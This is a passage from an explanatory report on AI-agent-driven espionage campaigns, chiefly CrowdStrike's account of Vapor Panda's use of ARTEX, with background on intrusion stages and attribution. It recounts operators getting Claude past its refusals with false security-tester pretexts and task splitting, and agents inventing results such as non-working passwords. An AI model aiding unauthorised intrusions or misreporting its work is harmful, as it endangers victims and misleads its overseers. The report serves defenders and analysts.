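# Vapor Panda's use of ARTEX AI agents against more than 200 organizations (October 2026)

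## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

On October 29, 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group had used teams of AI agents against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike calls the group Vapor Panda and describes it as "China-nexus", an analysts' term for groups they judge to serve Chinese state interests or have ties to them. The agents ran under ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but Vapor Panda used it without permission. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers 11 days of attacks, starting on October 17. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside the networks of nine organizations after breaking in, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese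 Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). All of these claims come from CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that neither the company's report nor the news site BleepingComputer's account of it cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

### How an intrusion runs

Breaking into a network takes a series of steps, each of which gives the attacker something needed for the next. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, keeps a public catalogue of what attackers do, sorted by purpose into 15 categories that range from gathering information about a victim to destroying its data. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Five of MITRE's categories are enough to follow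 most espionage cases: reconnaissance, initial access, discovery, privilege escalation and exfiltration.

In a hypothetical example, a fisheries ministry is about to negotiate fishing quotas with a neighbouring country, and that country's intelligence service wants to read the ministry's negotiating papers.

Reconnaissance is gathering information to plan an attack. The ministry's website lists 60 members of staff and gives one full email address, from which the attacker can work out the other 59. A scan of the ministry's internet addresses reveals the login page that staff use to read their email from home. The attacker has not yet broken into anything. The ministry could publish less and take unneeded services off the internet, but it cannot prevent this stage altogether.

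Initial access is the attacker's first entry. The attacker tries three common passwords against all 60 accounts, a technique called password spraying. Many guesses at one account would lock it, but a few guesses at each account usually trigger no alarm. One clerk's password is the season and the year, and the attacker guesses it. Either a ban on common passwords or a second login factor, such as a hardware key, would have stopped this attempt at the ministry.

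Discovery means finding out what is on the network. With the clerk's account, the attacker reads her mail, opens the shared folders and learns which servers the ministry has and who runs them. She has access to many folders that her work does not require, and limiting her access to what she needs would leave the attacker much less to read.

The quota papers are on a server that the clerk cannot open, so the attacker needs privilege escalation, a way to obtain higher permissions. A setup file that a technician left in a shared folder six years ago contains an administrator's password, which nobody has changed since. The well-known fix is to keep passwords out of files and replace them on a schedule. The NCSC calls an administrator's account the attacker's "Holy Grail", because an attacker who controls one system can install tools that find and take over others. On a network of Windows machines,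 the most valuable account belongs to a domain administrator, who controls every computer managed through the network's central directory.

The attacker now installs a backdoor, malicious software that lets the attacker return even after the clerk picks a better password. Security software on the server might catch it. If it does not, the ministry has to find and remove the backdoor or rebuild the server.

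Exfiltration is the theft of the data. The attacker copies the quota papers to a rented server abroad during office hours, when the traffic stands out least. A file server seldom needs to contact an unfamiliar machine in another country, and a rule blocking such connections would at least have forced the attacker to look for another way to get the papers out.

Real intrusions are less orderly. The NCSC notes that stages may repeat, and an attacker who gains an administrator's account will often start exploring again with the added access. The pace also varies. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, summarizes a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky described in November 2026. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source testing framework built around a language model. They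 broke in manually through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the AI-directed software, it secured its foothold and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database, all in less than an hour. A defender who checked alerts once a day could easily have seen the alerts from that last hour only after the database had been exported.

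### Penetration tests and the tools they share with attackers

A professional tester hired by the fisheries ministry might take all of these steps. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", and compares it to a medical check-up that finds high blood pressure before it does harm. A test differs from an attack in the arrangements around it. CHECK is the scheme under which approved companies test British government systems. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* requires that the customer has contracted for the work and that a team leader is accountable for the test and reachable throughout, so the ministry would know whom to call if a scan crashed its mail server.

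A program that tries passwords against a login page works the same way whether or not a contract exists, and making a tool less capable for attackers would also make it less useful to testers. In 2016 the NCSC already counted testers' tools among attackers' "commodity" capabilities, meaning those that anyone can get and use without much skill. It observed that attackers often turn to such tools first, even those who could build something better.

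The best-known precedent is Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing program that the company Fortra owns and licenses. According to Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*, criminals stole older versions and made cracked copies. Britain's National Crime Agency dates the spread of pirated versions to the mid-2010s and connects them with investigations into several large ransomware operations. In June 2024, after more than two and a half years of preparation, the agency led an international action against 690 instances of the illicit software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86 percent) were offline, though taking a server down does not delete the attacker's own copy of the program. ARTEX's developers, by contrast, first released it as open source, so its early users did not need to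 steal or crack it.

### What an agent is

Cobalt Strike gives its user remote control of a compromised machine, but a person still has to decide what to do with it. An AI agent makes some of those decisions. People have defined "agent" in many ways. The software developer Simon Willison says a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

In each round of the loop, a program sends the language model a text containing the goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the whole text back. This continues until the model reports that it has reached the goal, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. The model only produces text, which the program turns into commands, so the model never connects directly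 to the network under attack. ARTEX is such a program. It contains no language model, so its operator, the person who sets its targets and goals, has to connect it to one.

A fixed attack script also runs tools in sequence, but its author chose the sequence beforehand. At the fisheries ministry, a script might log in as the clerk, open a folder called "IT" and search it for passwords. If the ministry has named the folder "Systems", the script finds nothing and ends. An agent reads the error message, lists the folders and tries the most likely one. Willison's *Building effective agents* reports a related distinction made by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. They call a system a "workflow" if its language models follow a path set by a programmer, and an "agent" if the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". By that standard, a script that uses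 a language model to write one convincing e-mail is a workflow.

This freedom increases the amount of text the model has to process, which providers measure in tokens, units that are often parts of words. In the simplest design, the model rereads the entire record at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 100,000 tokens at the hundredth step and about five million over all hundred steps. Total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, unless the program shortens the record along the way.

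Agents also make mistakes that a script cannot make. A model may mistake an error page for a successful login and continue as if it had access, or report that it copied a file when the copy failed. Much stays the same for the defender. If the ministry's mail page requires a second login factor, neither an agent nor a script can get in with the clerk's password alone, though the agent will move on to something else sooner.

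### How a security company learns of an attack

Much of what the public knows about intrusions comes from companies that sell protection against them. CrowdStrike (2026) says it bases its annual *Threat Hunting Report* on the work of threat hunters and intelligence analysts who track more than 290 named adversaries. Their evidence comes mainly from sensors on customers' machines, servers that attackers leave open, and investigations after a breach.

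An endpoint sensor is security software on a laptop or server that records which programs start, which accounts log in and which other machines they contact, and that can block what looks suspicious. If the ministry's file server had one, an analyst might see an administrator's account log in from the clerk's computer and start copying files. Sensor records are strong evidence because they are made on the victim's machines as events happen, but machines without a sensor produce no such records. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), an attacker who avoids sensors will tend to end up on internal servers, network appliances, the systems developers use to build software, and long-running Linux machines. The company also cannot see organizations that buy sensors from a competitor or don't buy them at all, so a count of victims based on its sensors partly reflects its customer list.

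Attackers need their own servers and sometimes misconfigure them. A wrong setting can let anyone who finds the address read the tools, target lists and stolen files. If the attacker uses agents, an exposed server may also hold their transcripts, which are step-by-step records of instructions, actions and results. Security companies scan the internet for such servers, as the private partners of Fortra and the police did in the Cobalt Strike operation. On October 7, 2026, three weeks before the Vapor Panda report, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that the company had traced through the attacker's infrastructure.

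An attacker's open server can reveal victims that aren't customers of any security company, but it gives the attacker's view of events. A target list shows only which organizations the attacker intended to attack. A transcript includes the agent's errors about what it achieved, and a file with the ministry's name on it may have been stolen earlier by someone else. One open server also doesn't show how many closed ones the same group is running.

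Incident response is the investigation that begins after a victim notices something wrong and calls for help. Responders examine disks and logs inside the network, and they can often establish how the attacker got in, when, and what data left the network. No other source gives as much detail about a single victim. But incident response misses attacks that nobody notices, a limit the UK government also acknowledges in its official statistics on security breaches. Old logs may be gone by the time anyone looks. There may also be too few responders. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) relays an NBC News report from November 2026 that responders had turned away some organizations seeking emergency assistance.

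CrowdStrike sells an endpoint sensor called Falcon, as Bot Mutiny notes, and an alarming report is good for sales. This doesn't mean the findings are false, but it is a reason to ask which observation supports each number, since outsiders can rarely examine the raw records.

### Targeted, probably compromised, confirmed compromised

An organization counts as targeted if somebody has attacked or probed it, whether or not the attacker got in. The fisheries ministry would still count if none of the three passwords had worked on any of the 60 accounts. The NCSC uses "targeted attack" more narrowly, for an attack on an organization that the attacker has singled out, often after long preparation, rather than on whoever happens to be vulnerable. In a count of targets, the word implies neither such preparation nor any damage.

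A probable compromise is one where evidence suggests the attack succeeded, but nobody has directly observed the attacker inside the network. For example, an analyst might find a list of a ministry's user accounts on the attacker's server, in the format that the ministry's internal directory produces. The attacker most likely got in, but the list could also have leaked years ago. CrowdStrike grades such judgements by confidence. Digital Terminal's *CrowdStrike Unveils WARP PANDA, a Sophisticated China-Nexus Threat Actor* quotes the company forecasting "with moderate confidence" that another group would continue its spying, based on that group's skills and its focus on long-term access. Moderate confidence describes how well the evidence supports a conclusion. It is not a percentage, and two analysts could reasonably disagree over where it begins.

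To confirm a compromise, somebody must observe the intrusion itself, for example in a sensor's record of the attacker's commands or by finding the backdoor on the ministry's server. CrowdStrike's nine cases meet a slightly stricter test, because the company confirmed post-exploitation activity, meaning what an attacker does after getting in. An attacker who logs in once with the clerk's password and does nothing else has compromised the ministry but would not be included in that count.

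A confirmed count is therefore a minimum, and how far it falls below the true number depends on how much of the victims' networks anyone could see. Adding probable cases makes the total more accurate if the evidence for them is good, but inflates it if the evidence is poor. CrowdStrike combined confirmed and probable cases when it said that about 70 percent of Vapor Panda's targets were either confirmed or moderate-confidence compromises. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reported that statement under a headline that counted 140 compromised targets.

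## Vapor Panda since 2021 and the case for linking it to China

CrowdStrike first identified the group in February 2021, according to the company's public profile, *Vapor Panda*. The group was exploiting ProxyLogon, a chain of four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which many organizations use to run their own mail servers. Together, the flaws let an outsider run programs on the server without a password. Microsoft released patches in March 2021, so no update could have stopped the attack in February. Organizations then had to install the patches and also search their servers for backdoors, because a patch does not remove an intruder already inside.

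CrowdStrike first tracked this activity under the provisional name VexatiousTemper. It now lists the group's aims as gathering intelligence and stealing intellectual property. Bot Mutiny reports that CrowdStrike found the group has mainly targeted governments, think tanks, and energy and extractive companies since 2021, and that CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI-driven tools before October 2026.

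### Why one group has several names

Security companies name groups separately because each company has different evidence, and one that adopted a competitor's name would be vouching for evidence it has mostly not seen. When analysts find an intrusion, they compare its malware, servers, working hours and targets with those of earlier cases. They group cases that match well enough into an activity cluster, and give the cluster a permanent name if it stays consistent as they add cases. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China, and Microsoft uses "Typhoon".

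The Hacker News reported that Vapor Panda overlaps with a cluster that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries. CrowdStrike's profile also lists Earth Estries as a "community identifier", a name that others use. The two clusters may still not be the same group. If they shared servers, for example, one team might be behind both, with each company seeing part of its work, or two teams might have rented servers from the same supplier. Trend Micro's findings about Earth Estries are therefore probably but not certainly part of Vapor Panda's history.

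### What Trend Micro found about Earth Estries

Trend Micro first described Earth Estries in August 2023 and judged that it had been active since at least 2020. The Hacker News' *Earth Estries* (2023) lists government and technology targets in the Philippines, Taiwan, Malaysia, South Africa, Germany and the United States. Trend Micro did not attribute the group to any country at the time, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Earth Estries’ Cyberespionage Group Targets Government, Tech Sectors*. Trend Micro's *Game of Emperor*, published in November 2024, calls Earth Estries a Chinese group.

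By then its researchers had counted more than 20 compromised organizations in at least 13 countries, including Brazil, Eswatini and Vietnam. The attackers had targeted governments and internet providers since 2020, and from mid-2022 they also targeted companies that serve them. In one case they planted a rootkit, malware that hides deep in the operating system, on the machines of a contractor to a region's main telecommunications provider. Attackers can reach clients through a contractor because clients tend to trust their contractors' connections. A client can reduce the risk by giving each contractor access only to the systems it maintains and by monitoring that access as closely as any other outside connection.

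The group mostly got in through publicly known flaws in internet-facing servers, including VPN gateways, firewalls and, again, Exchange through ProxyLogon. Promptly installing the available patches would have closed these flaws. Once inside, the attackers moved between machines with ordinary Windows administration tools, which security software tends to ignore. Organizations can limit which accounts and computers may use these tools, so that unexpected use stands out.

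Trend Micro divided the attacks into two campaigns. One targeted telecommunications companies and governments, and intruders had been in most of the victims' networks for several years. The other hit Taiwan's government and a chemical company in October 2023. In February 2024 the researchers found an open folder on one of the attackers' servers and downloaded stolen files from it. They believe the files came from an American non-profit. Most were financial, personnel and business documents, but some concerned military units and federal agencies.

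Trend Micro suspects that several teams work under the Earth Estries name, each with its own region or industry, while others manage the servers. In August 2024, a server at a Southeast Asian telecommunications company contacted a control address that the attackers had used for years against a government agency in the region, which suggests the two operations are connected. Trend Micro speculates that someone had set up the backdoor incorrectly. A shared control server is usually stronger evidence of a connection than shared malware, because whoever runs the server can send commands to the infected machines.

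### The connection to Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that became widely known in late 2024 for break-ins at American telecommunications companies. Trend Micro lists the name among Earth Estries' aliases, but says in the same article that it lacks sufficient evidence to connect Earth Estries with those break-ins. The reason is that Microsoft uses the name for two groups that other companies call FamousSparrow and GhostEmperor, and Trend Micro could confirm only that some of Earth Estries' methods overlap with theirs.

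Not all companies have followed Microsoft. ESET, the security company that exposed FamousSparrow in 2021, still tracks it under that name. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026) describes FamousSparrow as continuing to spy in South America between April and September 2026. Vapor Panda's October targets included Latin American foreign ministries, but more than one Chinese group could easily be interested in the same region.

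Linking Vapor Panda to Salt Typhoon thus relies on several successive overlaps, and the link becomes less certain with each one. Vapor Panda can share servers with one part of Earth Estries, and FamousSparrow can share methods with another part, without Vapor Panda and FamousSparrow being connected. These sources don't establish that Vapor Panda took part in the American telecommunications break-ins.

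### BLOODALCHEMY

At the nine organizations where CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity, the attackers installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY, which starts through DLL sideloading. Many Windows programs load helper files, called libraries, from their own folder without checking who made them. The attacker copies a legitimate, digitally signed program onto the victim's computer and places a malicious library beside it, under the name the program looks for. When the program starts, it loads the library, and the malicious code runs inside software that security products tend to treat as safe. Trent notes that in October the attackers also renamed the legitimate program after a standard Windows process. Organizations can allow programs and libraries to run only from approved folders, and can set alerts for familiar programs that start in unusual locations with an unfamiliar library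 beside them.

The backdoor is modular, so an operator can send extra functions to an infected machine. A sample from another campaign had three functions built in, for recording keystrokes, copying the clipboard, and running programs under a different user's account.

The Hacker News calls BLOODALCHEMY a derivative of ShadowPad, an older backdoor that several Chinese groups share. Another relative is Deed RAT, which Trend Micro calls SNAPPYBEE and found among Earth Estries' tools. The sample with the three built-in functions came from a campaign called SilkParasite, which the security company Bitdefender uncovered after detecting an infection at a Central Asian government body in late 2025. Zugec (2026), in *SilkParasite*, reported in August 2026 that the attackers had used seven families of remote-control malware, including BLOODALCHEMY, and had prepared bait documents for government bodies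 in all five Central Asian countries. Bitdefender counted about 65 infections with the most common family. That number is a maximum, because one computer could appear under more than one identifier.

Bitdefender linked SilkParasite to China with medium confidence. One of the other malware families had appeared in earlier Chinese espionage, some internet addresses were on the network of state-owned China Unicom, and the choice of victims fitted Chinese interests. But the company declined to name a group, and Zugec warned that "shared tooling ecosystems are not the same as a single controlling actor". Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, accordingly lists SilkParasite as an activity cluster, not an established group. Greig (2026) was less careful and named China in the headline, *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware*. *Central Asian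 Government Agencies Targeted in New Cyberespionage Campaign* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) pointed out that the researchers had offered no evidence that the Chinese authorities were involved.

Zugec also connects BLOODALCHEMY to FamousSparrow, whose main backdoor was Deed RAT. Trend Micro suspects that Earth Estries gets some of its tools from suppliers that serve several groups. If so, finding BLOODALCHEMY on a server is good evidence that the intruder has access to a Chinese supply of malware, but weak evidence of which group it is. A rare configuration or a reused encryption key could narrow the list of suspects.

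### The grounds for the October attribution

The attribution of the October campaign combines three claims: that the operator has ties to China, that the operator belongs to Vapor Panda, and that Vapor Panda works for the Chinese state. The published evidence mostly supports the tie to China.

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, timestamped in China Standard Time, in which someone instructed the agents in Chinese. A passage marked as a "human instruction" is better evidence of the operator's language than the agents' own output. The timestamps are weaker evidence, because anyone can change a computer's time zone, and Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines keep the same time as China. Trent quotes an instruction to find computers without "猎鹰", which he identifies as slang among mainland Chinese attack testers for CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor. It is also an ordinary Chinese word for "falcon",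 so a Chinese speaker from elsewhere might have used it too.

BLOODALCHEMY adds a technical link to the Chinese malware supply. The group's choice of targets also fits a tie to China. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Kapko that the group tends to focus on sectors and regions that Beijing considers "economically or politically important". That description covers many organizations, and other governments would also want to read a foreign ministry's mail. But a tie to China is still the most likely explanation, because a false trail would have had to include the language, the malware and the targets, and there is no sign of one.

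Outsiders have to rely more on CrowdStrike's judgement for the claim that the operator was Vapor Panda. Bot Mutiny, Kapko and KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) all repeat the identification without explaining which servers, malware versions or habits match the group's earlier intrusions. CrowdStrike may well have such matches, but security companies often keep them private so that attackers do not learn what to change. CrowdStrike cannot have identified Vapor Panda from the use of ARTEX alone, because it considers this campaign separate from the ARTEX attacks that Microsoft attributed to another group, Storm-0940.

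The claim of state sponsorship has the least public evidence. CrowdStrike lists the group's motivation as "State-Sponsored", and Kapko called the group state-backed, but neither named an agency that directs it. Spying on foreign ministries is more useful to a government than to ordinary criminals, which makes a state customer plausible, but the operators could be officials, contractors or freelancers who sell what they find.

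### China's response

Kapko, Bot Mutiny and KIberblick quoted no Chinese official in their coverage of the Vapor Panda report, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's responses to other hacking accusations earlier in 2026 show its general position.

On July 14, spokesperson Lin Jian responded to reports that the United States and Paraguay had found an infiltration of Paraguayan government systems and linked it to China. He said China opposes hacking and combats it in accordance with the law, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China firmly opposes U.S. using "cybersecurity" to smear China*, 2026). He also accused Washington of using cybersecurity to advance its geopolitical agenda and urged other countries not to serve as its tools.

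Lin repeated the position on August 27, after American authorities seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms that they attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) quotes him as saying that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong". Lin also accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported the same rejection in *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026).

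Neither statement concerned ARTEX or Vapor Panda. The ministry gives nearly the same answer to different accusations, so its answer is weak evidence of whether any one of them is true. Its complaint about missing evidence is partly justified when an attribution depends on comparisons that have not been published.

### Gaining and keeping access

CrowdStrike describes the group's established mission as "access development", which means getting into networks and keeping a way back in. In the fisheries ministry example, such a group might install its backdoor in spring, months before the quota talks begin in autumn. Intruders spent years in the networks of Earth Estries' victims, which fits this description. The attacks on contractors also fit, since access to one contractor can give access to many clients.

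CrowdStrike believes ARTEX let the group carry out this same task on a larger scale. The Hacker News quotes the company as writing that such tools allow "a small team to pursue a wider target set than manual operations would support". KIberblick similarly describes the probable purpose as gaining more access in less time. The BLOODALCHEMY backdoors support this reading, because an attacker who only wanted to copy some files and leave would need them less.

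The October targets match the group's earlier record less closely. They included pharmaceutical, nuclear and financial organizations in the United States, which are outside the sectors that CrowdStrike names as the group's main targets since 2021. The group may have received new orders, or it may have always wanted such targets and only now had the capacity to pursue them. CrowdStrike's profile already listed intellectual property theft among the group's aims, which supports the second explanation. Eleven days of activity are too few to decide between the two.

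The expansion was also faster than Zugec had forecast in August. Zugec expected the most capable espionage groups to adopt AI slowly and selectively, because they succeed by staying hidden and large numbers of automated attacks leave many traces. Two months later, Vapor Panda was running agents on a large scale. One possible reason is that access had become cheap, so the group could quickly replace a lost foothold and had less reason to avoid being noticed. Meyers told Kapko that spreading such a campaign across 200 targets "costs them very little".

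## Intrusions run by AI before ARTEX, 2025 to mid-2026

CrowdStrike described Vapor Panda as the first state-linked attacker it had seen use AI agents "at this scale", which doesn't rule out smaller cases or cases that other companies saw. Anthropic had reported one almost a year earlier, and by the summer of 2026 investigators had recovered the files of several other attackers who used language models to do much of their hacking.

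### Anthropic's report of November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group attacked roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims.

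The group had built its own framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Most of the tools Claude ran were ordinary open-source testing programs. In one example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a web server fetch pages from inside its own network. Claude wrote and tested the attack code, then waited for a human to approve its use.

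Humans chose the targets and approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and the final selection of data to steal. Anthropic estimates that each campaign required perhaps four to six such decisions. In the example above, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Stealing a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

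Anthropic estimates, from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It did not define a unit of work, so the percentage is hard to check. Judging by the times in the two examples, the human share would be only about 3 to 5 percent. The pace is better evidence of autonomy, because at the operation's peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have typed. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its summary and corrected this a day after publication.

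Claude also invented results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which took up some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses, and by giving Claude tasks that looked harmless on their own. A model that sees only one step has little evidence of whether the system's owner has agreed to a test. The deception worked until the sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems.

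Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. Banning an account does not remove an attacker from a victim's network. Anthropic saw signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

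### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers soon complained that the report gave them little they could use. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Investigators normally publish indicators of compromise, such as the attacker's internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organizations can search their own records for signs of the same attacker. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, called such indicators the most important of the missing details. According to CyberScoop, the researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained none and that existing security products could detect the techniques.

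Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with, but did not want to make them public. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, had some of the same concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

Klein's answer helps those partners but leaves everyone else unable to check the account. The missing indicators might not have helped defenders much, though. If the attackers mainly used common testing programs, finding one on a network proves little, because legitimate testers use them too. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to see how the humans and the AI divided the work, because the requests passed through its own service. It was less able to judge what happened inside the victims' networks, and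 it had a commercial interest in the report's advice that defenders should use AI.

Another objection, made in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut Anthropic's claim of a dangerous new capability. This is a fair objection to the idea that Claude was an exceptionally good hacker. It matters less for espionage, where one ministry's mail may be worth 25 failures, especially if each failure takes only a few minutes of a person's time.

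### Cases from the attackers' own files

Several cases from 2026 have better public evidence, because investigators recovered plans, logs or stolen data that the attackers left behind. They differ in how much the AI decided.

In the largest of these intrusions, AI mostly gave advice. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. Some organizations owned several of the firewalls, so the number of victims was smaller. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found the attacker's plans, source code and victims' settings on a publicly accessible server. Commercial language models had written the plans and many of the tools, but a person ran them. The firewalls had weak passwords, no second login factor, and login pages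 open to the internet. Taking those pages off the internet or requiring a second factor would have stopped the attacker.

AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. When a target had installed its patches or closed the connections the attack needed, the attacker usually failed and moved on to an easier one. The models could write a technically correct plan, but the attacker could not adapt it when the network differed from what the plan assumed.

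AI played a more active part in a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. The break-in lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit Security attributed it to one person using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and said the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records on citizens. Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, according to the news site Hackread. Claude Code ran about 75 percent of the commands sent to government computers.

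This percentage is easier to interpret than Anthropic's because commands can be counted. There were about five commands for every prompt, so the attacker was still giving instructions throughout, even if the AI issued most of the commands. The attacker initially posed as a participant in a bug bounty program, in which organizations pay outsiders to report flaws, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. GTG-1002 used a similar pretext.

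### An agent that chose its own targets

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a case in which the human did much less. The attacker was a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, whom Unit 42 describes as an opportunist and does not link to the state. The attacker connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free, general-purpose agent framework, and sent it instructions through Telegram.

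Unit 42 recovered one initial task and no further human input from a session on May 7, 2026. The agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84, one of them running a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because a necessary setting was switched off on that server. The agent concluded that Langflow was too rare to be worth more effort. It then compared ten other types of software, looked up published attack code and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, which a search engine for internet-connected machines had found at more than 25,000 addresses in China.

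The agent sampled about 100 of these, apparently to save computing costs, and probed about 40. Three ran vulnerable versions of n8n. The attack also needed a web form that accepted files from anyone, but the forms the agent found required a login. It scanned more than 50 further machines without finding a suitable one, and the record ends there. Patches for n8n already existed, and the login requirement protected servers whose owners had not installed them.

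Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets, but this figure combines the agent's attempts with the attacker's manual attacks. All the confirmed damage came from the manual attacks. The attacker stole data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a device that handles remote logins, and ran commands on 11 servers used for data analysis. The NetScaler flaw exposed parts of the device's memory, which can contain the credentials of people who are logged in. Owners need to install the patch and end all open sessions, because a stolen session can remain usable after the patch. There may be more victims, because the attacker had deleted a list of further targets.

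Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow because looser settings on a target system would have let it in, but the agent found no such system among those it tried. The agent also exposed the whole operation when the attacker asked it to start a file server. It shared the entire home directory, including the target lists, the access keys and its own logs.

### Unattended attacks that succeeded

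*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, draws on prompt logs and other files that attackers left on computers. Talos found that results depended heavily on the attacker's own skill. One French-speaking operator used AI to build a program that exploited React2Shell, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on certain web servers. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the names of the output files suggest that the operator stole data from 54 of them, or about 0.6 percent. Owners could fix the flaw with a patch, but they also had to replace any passwords and keys stored on a server that the attacker had reached.

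The AI in that case mainly built and ran a pipeline. Talos also described Hephaestus, a private framework with more than a dozen specialized agents, including one for scouting and one for attacking. It could go from gathering information to installing lasting access with no human action in between. Its operators ran several campaigns over several months and compromised a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Its methods included trying passwords from earlier data leaks, which fail if people have changed them or need a second factor to log in. As with GTG-1002, each agent received only part of the attack, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused.

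A similar case is known mostly secondhand. *Eight AI Agents Grind Through Government Firewalls* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) relays an account by the Israeli security company Dream, which described agents compromising government systems in Asia over four days in early July. Dream recovered 1,395 files documenting 12 waves of attacks.

### What the trend figures measure

These cases don't show how common such attacks were. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) puts the growth in "AI-enabled adversary activity" at 89 percent in 2025, but this category is much broader than agents that break into networks. It would include a criminal who asks a chatbot for a short script. The most common use of AI that CrowdStrike saw was writing malicious code or commands.

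CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as humans do. A lead is a signal that might deserve a closer look. The company handles more than 14 million leads a day and sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year, roughly one for every 140,000 leads. A customer's own programming agent could presumably trigger a lead, so the ratio is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

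The number of intrusions CrowdStrike counted grew by about 4 percent in the year to June 2026, compared with 27 percent the year before. The two years are not strictly comparable because CrowdStrike had just started to include automated attacks, but there is no sign of a surge. AI may have changed attackers' methods before it affected the number of intrusions.

### What remained new

A China-linked group had already reached more than 200 organizations before ARTEX. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* found that password spraying by Murky Panda affected more than 340 American organizations. An ordinary script can spray passwords, so CrowdStrike's "at this scale" is a claim about agents, which can choose a different method for each target.

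Before ARTEX appeared in July 2026, AI had already chosen and carried out the steps of real intrusions, and GTG-1002 had shown that a state-linked group could use AI this way to attack several organizations at once. Hephaestus also ran several campaigns against real organizations, so Trent is too dismissive in describing the earlier agent attacks of 2026 as mostly laboratory work or single operations. But no attacker in these cases had used a freely available tool to run many successful intrusions at the same time. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, Hephaestus was private, and the agent running on the free Hermes software never broke into its targets.

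## How ARTEX works, as published in July 2026

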